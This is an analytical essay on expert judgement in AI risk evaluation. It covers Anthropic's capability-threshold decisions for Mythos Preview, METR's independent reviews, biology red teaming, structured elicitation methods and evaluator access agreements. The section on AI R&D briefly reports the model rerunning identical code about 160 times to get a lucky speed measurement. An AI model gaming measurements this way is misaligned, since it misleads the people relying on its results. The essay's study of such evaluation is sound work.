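In April 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos Preview had crossed a capability threshold for AI research and development (R&D). A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer has said will trigger further safeguards or analysis. A model crosses this one if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it automates research and so speeds up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

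For earlier models, Anthropic had used a set of automated research tasks to rule this out. The tasks call for skills that a model would probably need before it could speed up research, so failing them was evidence that a model fell short of the threshold, but passing them was not evidence that it had crossed it, because real research takes much more. Mythos Preview made one computation about 399 times faster, above the 300 times treated as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Anthropic says the model beat the top human thresholds on all the tasks, but its results table lists a score of 77% on a compiler-writing task with a threshold of 90%. Anthropic published the scores for comparison with other models and did not use them in its decision.

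The main evidence was daily use by staff, who had been working with versions of the model since 24 February. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination under the company's safety policy, talked to employees and observed how research was going. The officer concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic calls this an informed decision but admits that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

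Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected both numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings, but if a company holds them mainly with people who gave the alarming answer, they can only push the numbers down.

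If the 18 people are treated as a random sample, one out of 18 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 26%. Even a survey of the whole company would measure only how many people believe the model can replace an engineer, which is weak evidence about whether it can.

METR had already criticised a similar survey. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February determination for Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on the answers of 16 staff. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed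 based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview's failures to give readers some idea of what staff had seen. In one, while trying to speed up a program, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a favourable measurement by chance. In another, it wrote a technical tutorial in which the user was still finding errors after asking twice for a fact-check. These examples make the officer's view easier to understand, but they can't show how often the model fails, because Anthropic found them by searching reports of problems.

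Anthropic found it harder to rule out that the model was speeding up progress. An index that combines many benchmarks showed Anthropic's models improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the change in trend. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the speed-up. It interviewed the people behind the main advances and found that the models of the time had given them little help. It also noted that the index reflected the work done to build Mythos Preview, not what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. When staff looked into several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution, they found the contributions were smaller than claimed.

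The remaining argument concerned productivity gains among technical staff, who estimated that the model made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. In the simplest mathematical model, the speed-up in progress equals the productivity gain raised to some power. If a 40-fold gain is needed to double the pace, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 1.3 times. If the power were 0.5, a fourfold gain would be enough to double the pace.

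The fourfold figure is itself a judgement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely if it means that AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything. People seem to report larger gains in speed than in useful output. In a survey by METR (2026), the median reported gain was threefold for speed but 1.4- to 2-fold for the value of work, and METR doubted the size of even those figures.

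Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model. It described the interviews as its most direct evidence about what caused the acceleration, but also as the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly.

### Expert red teaming in biology

The same system card contains a better-documented use of expert judgement. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The higher one covers models that could significantly help more capable groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make new weapons that could cause far more harm than COVID-19.

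More than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, probed a version of the model without safeguards. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Anthropic also ran two trials in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, had up to 16 hours to write a plan. For each method, Anthropic stated what result would count as a sign of notable capability:

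| Method | Result that would count | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings, lower threshold | Median of 2 or more | Median of 2 |
| Expert ratings, higher threshold | At least a third of experts, and no fewer than three, give a 4 | No expert gave a 4 |
| Protocol for recovering a published virus | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18, on average | 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
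| Plan for a catastrophic scenario, ten participants | One plan that graders judge both much improved by the model and credible | None |

Readers can see which results would have changed Anthropic's mind. If there were exactly 12 experts and none gave a 4, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar experts who would give one is 22%, below the one-third that the benchmark requires. The panel was therefore just about large enough for its purpose, provided its members were typical of experts in the field.

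The expert ratings and the trial results also serve as checks on each other. Experts said the model was good at pulling together published research but tended to suggest complicated plans over practical ones and rarely challenged a bad idea. The outside experts who graded the scenario trial independently noticed that it elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without objecting. In the virus trial, participants using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

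One red teamer raised a problem that affects all expert ratings of how much a model helps. Several experts felt that the model helped most in the areas they knew least about, perhaps partly because they couldn't recognise its errors there.

Anthropic judged that the model did not reach the higher threshold. It said that confidence either way was hard to justify for the lower threshold, and it applied the safeguards anyway.

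### Later judgements

Anthropic's next cards and reports relied on the April judgement and gradually became less reassuring. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks remained low. Comparing a new model with one that experts have already assessed saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one.

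Anthropic's August risk report covered the period up to 15 July. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report kept the risk from automated R&D at "low", but with noticeably less conviction because the best task-based tests were saturated. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that recent cybersecurity incidents had prompted Anthropic to raise its estimate of a separate risk, misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations, from "very low" to "low".

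Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up in research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a less definite private version, which added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. The public wording was a defensible summary of that estimate, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it might be to its own threshold.

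*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by late September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The definition of the threshold had changed in the meantime. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research. This version is more specific than the April one, but people comparing successive judgements need to check that they use the same definition.

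### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check on these judgements is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and data on the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not test those models.

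METR compared the recent pace of improvement with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, all evidence | About 2 times the earlier pace; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's benchmark index alone | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
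| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

The 95% interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about how difficult the benchmarks are, and METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The ratio of the later pace to the earlier one also depends on whether the earlier period was typical. If Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year on the index before late 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9, but it falls to 1.6 if the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal pace was 12.

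METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its 80% estimate for AI's share was much more subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. Under the simple power rule that matches Anthropic's April figures, a twelvefold productivity gain would make progress about 1.6 times faster.

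Readers can only partly check the benchmark analysis, and can barely check much of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers would have needed judgement to interpret it even without the redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

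METR has fewer reasons than Anthropic to favour a particular answer. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so at least it did not simply confirm what it already believed.

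The assessment gives some support to Anthropic's judgement in April. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim that human researchers were behind the gains in Mythos Preview. METR was more critical of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

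Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. That conclusion depends partly on how the rule is read. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the original pace. This falls just short if the rule requires AI by itself to double progress, but is enough if the rule requires doubled progress that is plausibly attributable to AI. Since the estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a company that wants early warning should probably act as though it has crossed the threshold.

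### How far to trust such judgements

People who work with a model every day see things that no test includes, and it would be a mistake to ignore this evidence because it has no error bar. A test of programming speed would not have revealed that Mythos Preview reran identical code in search of a lucky result. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. A benchmark would not have shown this change either.

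Daily use is a much poorer guide to quantities. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI tools had sped them up, but the tools had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff have newer tools and may well be right that they work much faster, but their confidence is not good evidence of how much faster.

A more serious objection is that the people making these judgements often work for the company that built the model, and outsiders can't check what they say. The miscounted survey answer came to light because METR reviewed the report, and METR knew how close the August estimate was to two only because it had seen the private version. The eleven-month gap in the biology filters is worse in one respect, because the company's judgement could have rested on a partly switched-off safeguard without anyone being dishonest.

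A company's interests are also difficult to correct for, because they can bias its estimates upward or downward. A firm preparing to sell shares may want to look safe, but it may also want investors to believe that its technology is improving very quickly. A reader who assumes that all internal estimates are too low could be as wrong as one who takes the estimates at face value.

A stricter view is that expert judgement is acceptable only if the experts are independent, they document their reasons, and they state in advance what would change their minds. The judgements about Anthropic's models meet these conditions to different degrees:

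| Judgement | Independence | Documentation | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research threshold, April | Made inside the company, after outside testing by METR and others | Examples and survey totals, but little of the main basis | Mostly unstated; a productivity gain about ten times larger comes closest |
| Biology thresholds, April | Expert panel and outside graders, with the company drawing the conclusion | Rating scales, benchmarks and results | A stated benchmark for each method |
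| Research acceleration, November | Outside evaluator, dependent on the company for data | Methods and estimates, with most of the key evidence redacted | A list of ways in which the estimate could be too high or too low |

The stricter view is right about what makes a judgement worth relying on, but applying it without exception would leave decision-makers with no basis for a decision when tests can't settle the question. A workable compromise is to let a judgement that falls short of these conditions justify more caution, but not less. If a senior doctor has a bad feeling about the app that she can't fully explain, the health service can delay the launch while it investigates, but a good feeling she can't explain should not be enough to launch it. Anthropic followed something like this rule for the lower biology threshold, where it was unsure and applied safeguards anyway. It did not follow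 the rule for the research threshold, where it used a judgement it could not fully explain to support its conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold.

### Filling a gap or overriding a result

Experts can use their judgement to answer a question that the tests leave open, or to override a test result. Overriding is sometimes correct, since tests can be badly wrong, but it needs a much better justification than answering an open question, because people are far more likely to look for faults in a result they dislike.

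Anthropic used expert judgement to fill a gap left by its research tasks. High scores on those tasks had never been a sign that a model had crossed the threshold, so the judgement did not overrule an unwelcome result. It would have done so if the company had previously promised to treat a pass as crossing the threshold.

The benchmark index is a harder case. It showed an acceleration of between 1.86 and 4.3 times, against a threshold of about two, and Anthropic explained the figure using interviews that outsiders could not see. Anthropic set out a reasonable rule, under which a flat trend rules out acceleration due to AI and a steeper one needs further investigation. But it introduced the index with this model, so the rule and the result appeared in the same document. METR's later findings suggest that the explanation was at least partly right, but readers could not have known that in April.

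Reinterpreting a threshold can have the same effect as overriding a test. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the teams described in its higher biology threshold, because they made people more productive in general. It said this was not the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. This interpretation is sensible, since a threshold that almost every model crosses is useless, but a company that simply wanted to avoid crossing a threshold would say the same thing. Commenting on the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the definitions had changed again and complains that Anthropic concedes several objections without altering its conclusions.

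Evaluators can check their own judgement by asking whether they would have found the same fault in the test if the result had gone the other way. Suppose the health service's model passes only 20 of the 40 emergency questions, and a senior doctor who has used it for a month says that the questions were unrealistic. If she is right, they were just as unrealistic for a rival model that passed 36, and the service should discard both results. She should also be able to name the faulty questions, so that a colleague who hasn't seen the model's answers can confirm the faults. If she names only questions that the model failed, the service should keep the 50% score.

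## How can expert judgement be gathered so that it can be checked?

A doctor who names the faulty questions in a test gives her colleagues much more to examine than one who gives only a number. Suppose the health service's board asks five doctors how many patients the app will wrongly reassure about a heart attack in its first year. If the doctors talk it over and report "about 20", the board can't tell how unsure they were or whether four of them deferred to the most senior.

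Expert elicitation means collecting judgements by a set procedure that records what each expert thought and why. Three well-established procedures are the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model.

### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, and Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described it in a 1963 paper. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, set out the usual steps:

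1. Each expert receives the same question and briefing material.
2. The experts answer separately and write down their reasons.
3. A facilitator circulates a summary of the estimates and arguments, without names.
4. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

Suppose the five doctors first answer 5, 10, 20, 30 and 200. The doctor who said 200 explains that many patients describe a heart attack as indigestion. The others judge that argument without knowing whether a consultant or a trainee wrote it. If they then raise their own estimates, the record shows which argument changed their minds.

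In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method. They found that Delphi panels were generally more accurate than ordinary discussion groups or a simple average of separate answers, but not consistently better than other structured procedures.

People may also move towards the middle answer only because it is the middle, so close agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy. A facilitator can make this shift visible by publishing the first-round answers too. Delphi is slow, and three rounds typically take three to four months.

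### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Anca Hanea and colleagues described this variant of Delphi in 2017. Its main change is that the experts talk to each other:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the two bounds.
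2. **Discuss.** The experts see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. They share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but they don't have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second answers mathematically, often by averaging them.

Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the facilitator first has to convert their ranges to a common level. Suppose a doctor's best guess is 20 patients, with a range of 10 to 40 and 60% confidence. The usual way to get a 90% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 5 to 50. This is a rule of thumb, since the width of a range need not be proportional to the confidence level.

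Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) report in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that earlier research showed the discussion step makes answers more accurate.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert equal weight. The classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The facilitator knows the answers to these "seed" questions, but the experts don't.

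For each question, an expert gives three values, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, 50% the second and 95% the third. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's uncertainty is realistic, then across many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

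Suppose a careful expert and an overconfident one each answer ten seed questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected out of 10 | Careful expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The calibration score measures how surprising these counts would be if the expert's quantiles were right. As Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains, it starts from a statistic that compares each observed share s with the expected share p:

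T = 2 × (number of questions) × sum of s × ln(s/p)

For the careful expert, each of the two outer intervals contributes 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.05), and each of the two middle ones contributes 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.45). The sum is 0.044, so T is 0.89. For the overconfident expert, the same calculation gives a sum of 0.751 and a T of 15.0.

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. With four intervals, it comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The careful expert scores about 0.83 and the overconfident one about 0.002.

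Scoring experts on calibration alone would reward them for being vague. An expert whose ranges are so wide that they contain all ten true values, with five on each side of the median, still scores 0.55. Cooke therefore multiplies calibration by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

To calculate the information score for a question, the facilitator takes the smallest range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over that range:

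information = sum of p × ln(p/r)

Here r is the share of the range that each of the expert's intervals takes up. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 20, 40 and 60 give an information score of 0.56, and quantiles of 35, 40 and 45 give 1.76. If those are the two experts' averages over all ten questions, the careful expert's combined score is 0.83 × 0.56, or 0.46, and the overconfident expert's is 0.002 × 1.76, or less than 0.004. The careful expert therefore gets more than 99% of the weight, despite giving much wider ranges. The facilitator can also exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off, chosen to give the weighted panel its best score on the seed questions.

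### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they used the same formula and the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether the weights would help with new questions.

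Robert Clemen tested performance weights in 2008 by holding questions back, and found no reliable advantage. Cooke objected that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the panel's answer to that question.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reanalysed 33 newer studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights gave a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, but the equally weighted panels were better calibrated. A board that is mainly worried about a result falling outside the range may still prefer equal weights.

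Ten questions are also too few to tell experts apart reliably. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would still miss two or fewer of ten questions, as the careful expert did, in 38% of tests. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

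Adding seed questions helps less when their answers tend to be correlated. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seed questions for a forecast of future ones. These questions are relevant to the forecast, but one bad harvest or a fall in the pound can push many prices in the same direction. An expert who missed that one event would then be marked wrong on many questions.

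Calleo simulated this problem with perfectly calibrated experts, of whom about 5% should score below 0.05. When the questions were strongly related, 10% scored that low on a ten-question test and 62% on a 100-question test. The simplest correction replaces the number of questions with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. If the ten questions in the example carried as much information as five independent ones, the careful expert's calibration score would be 0.93 and the other's 0.06, a ratio of 16 instead of more than 400.

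Performance weights seem most useful for limiting the influence of a badly overconfident expert, and least useful for ranking experts who all did fairly well. Publishing the panel's answer under both equal and performance weights takes little extra work, and if the two answers differ widely, readers can see that the result depends on a few people.

### Expert panels on AI risk

A benchmark score doesn't measure how much harm a model could do. Since 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, have used expert panels to link scores to harm. Their first study, by Murray and colleagues, considered a criminal group trying to create and deploy malware inside a large company. Without a language model, the group had an assumed 25% chance of success. The researchers described a task from Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, and asked experts how likely the group would be to succeed with a model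 that could solve that task but nothing harder. They did this for five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours.

A larger study followed in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covered a whole ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Both studies used the IDEA protocol:

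| | Malware study | Ransomware study |
|---|---|---|
| Experts approached | 20 | 43 |
| Experts who completed it | 7, of whom the researchers excluded 2 for misreading the question | 9 |
| Estimates per expert, each round | 5 | Up to 50 |
| Time | Two-hour online workshop | Weeks or months, with one online discussion |

In the malware study, the experts estimated that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest Cybench tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The strongest models now score near the maximum on Cybench, so a scale based on its tasks can no longer distinguish between them.

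The experts worked in two groups, and the published answers show the effect of discussion. One group's complete answers to the fourth task ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards. This group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other group thought that neat puzzles were a poor guide to the messy work of building real malware, and settled on much lower figures. Lorenz and Fritz put the average gap between the two groups at 16.6 percentage points.

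Both groups had the same materials. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have reported a narrow range and missed the main disagreement. Running two panels is therefore an easy safeguard, even when each has only a few members. When five people have discussed a question in two groups, their judgements are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

In the ransomware study, experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The study calculates total risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Two experts who differ by a factor of two on each of these, in the same direction, will therefore differ by a factor of 16 on the total.

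The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they recognised that they could be wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right because they had a panel of only nine and call it a convenience sample.

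### Replacing panel members with language models

Nine experts giving 50 estimates twice is a lot of work for one scenario, and the ransomware study was one of nine. For the rest, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. On the scenario the experts had also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates implied increases in total risk that could be more than ten times as large as the model's.

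Lorenz and Fritz ran a similar procedure with several models and tested it on questions with known answers. Panels of five simulated experts used other agents' scores to predict how well an AI agent had done on a cybersecurity benchmark. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the other agents' average. The ranges that the simulated experts gave as plausible were much less trustworthy, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

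Experts simulated by the same model also answer so similarly that a panel of five is closer to one expert answering five times than to five separate people. In a rerun of the ransomware questions, specialists simulated by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. Switching to a different model changed the answer by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after.

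A great advantage of simulated experts is that researchers can repeat the exercise. Both models gave oddly low figures for the ransom that victims pay. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied two figures from the briefing, a 30% chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the gap largely disappeared. Language models therefore seem useful for testing a questionnaire before it goes to human experts. There is much less evidence for using them as the panel, because agreement with human experts doesn't show that the models are accurate, and the benchmark predictions were far easier than predicting a new kind of attack.

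### Known answers for unprecedented risks

Cooke's model needs seed questions that resemble the question of interest, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes to draw them from. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. Participants noted that even for cyberattacks, which are common, estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and records seldom show whether the attackers used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, it will also get harder to find out what attackers could do without it.

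Researchers can still test experts' predictions about some steps on the way to a catastrophe, because the answers will become known. For example, before a laboratory trial ends, experts can predict how many beginners will complete each task, as they did for the trial of virus-building skills. They can also forecast next quarter's benchmark scores or the number of reported incidents. The health service's doctors could predict how many of the next 400 conversations their colleagues will judge unacceptable.

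For unprecedented risks, seed questions are better for ruling experts out than for certifying them. An expert who answers them well may still misjudge an unprecedented event. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial could predict fairly well how long their tasks would take, but they misjudged the effect of AI on those times. But if six of an expert's ten 90% ranges miss the true answer on ordinary questions, there is little reason to trust that expert's narrow range for a catastrophe.

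### Independence

A scoring rule can't correct the bias of a panel chosen to give a certain answer. In the ransomware study, 34 of the 43 experts approached did not take part, and those with the strongest views may have been the most willing. An organisation can't force people to join, but it can have someone outside the project draw up the invitation list, include known critics, and publish how many people declined. Jackson and colleagues add that few people understand both AI and a field such as biology or cybersecurity, so a panel may need to combine different specialists.

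Experts who own shares in the developer, earn consulting fees from it or hope to work there have an obvious conflict of interest. Disclosing the conflict helps readers but doesn't remove the bias. A stricter rule would let these experts give evidence to the panel but not vote.

Blinding can reduce several kinds of pressure on experts. In the Brexit study, experts gave their estimates confidentially to an independent facilitator, who presented them anonymously. Evaluators can also hide which company made a model when experts rate its outputs. Someone working inside the company will know which company made the model, but a colleague who has not met the staff could review the evidence with the names removed.

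The record should include dissenting judgements in full. If four doctors estimate 20 cases and one estimates 200, the board needs to read the fifth doctor's reasons.

### Access and the right to publish

Independent experts can judge a company's models only on the evidence they are allowed to see, and the public can check their judgements only if the experts can publish them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR would get employee-like access. It also stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A Ukrainian news report, Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the publication terms.

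In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their own details, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research (six staff), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
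| Duration | "Ongoing", according to the September pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly matching Anthropic's own risk teams | On site, within a scope agreed for each project |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto it | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |
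| Comment on limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge.

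A narrow scope can be useful. Six people who spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own training may learn more about that question than a team with free access to the whole company. But they can't follow an unexpected lead outside the agreed scope, so whoever sets the scope limits which problems they can find. Anthropic's terms are better in this respect, but they still allow heavy redaction, as METR's October assessment showed. A right to publish conclusions therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will see the evidence.

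In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough to check Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges says that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can dismiss METR in a way that a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

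### What a written judgement should contain

METR's reviews offer some good examples of how to make expert judgement checkable. Its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report lists the private material it drew on, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence. It published the original review alongside the update, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states near the top that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

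Drawing on these examples and on the three procedures, a written expert judgement should contain:

1. The exact question, including the system version, the period and the assumptions, worded so that a later event or measurement could settle it where possible.
2. Who the experts are, who chose them, how many declined, and what interests they have in the answer. If they are anonymous, their qualifications should still appear.
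3. The evidence they saw, with non-public items marked, and anything they asked for but did not get.
4. Each expert's estimate and range before and after discussion, with the confidence level attached to the range.
5. The reasons for the estimates, with any dissent in the dissenter's own words.
6. The rule for combining the estimates, fixed in advance, with the equal-weight result and any scores on seed questions.
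7. What the experts would have to observe to change their minds. The doctors might agree to double their estimate if the app wrongly reassures more than ten heart attack patients in its first three months.
8. Who could edit or delay the document, what they removed, and whether the missing material affected the conclusions.

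## When should a way of measuring be revised or retired?

A measurement approach that was sound when evaluators designed it can become misleading as models, users and test conditions change. Under MEASURE 1.2 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, organisations regularly assess whether their metrics are still appropriate and update them, taking account of reported errors and effects on communities. Under MEASURE 2.13, they evaluate and document how well their metrics and testing processes work. NIST's notes on MEASURE 2.13 warn that metrics can be too simple, and that people may game them or come to rely on them in unexpected ways.

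The playbook prompts organisations to ask how often checks should happen, but it doesn't suggest an interval. Neither item specifies what should trigger an extra review or who decides that a metric has failed.

### Six reasons to review a test

The health service could fill these gaps by agreeing in advance on six triggers for a review of its 200-question test:

| Trigger | What to check | Who decides | What to record |
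|---|---|---|---|
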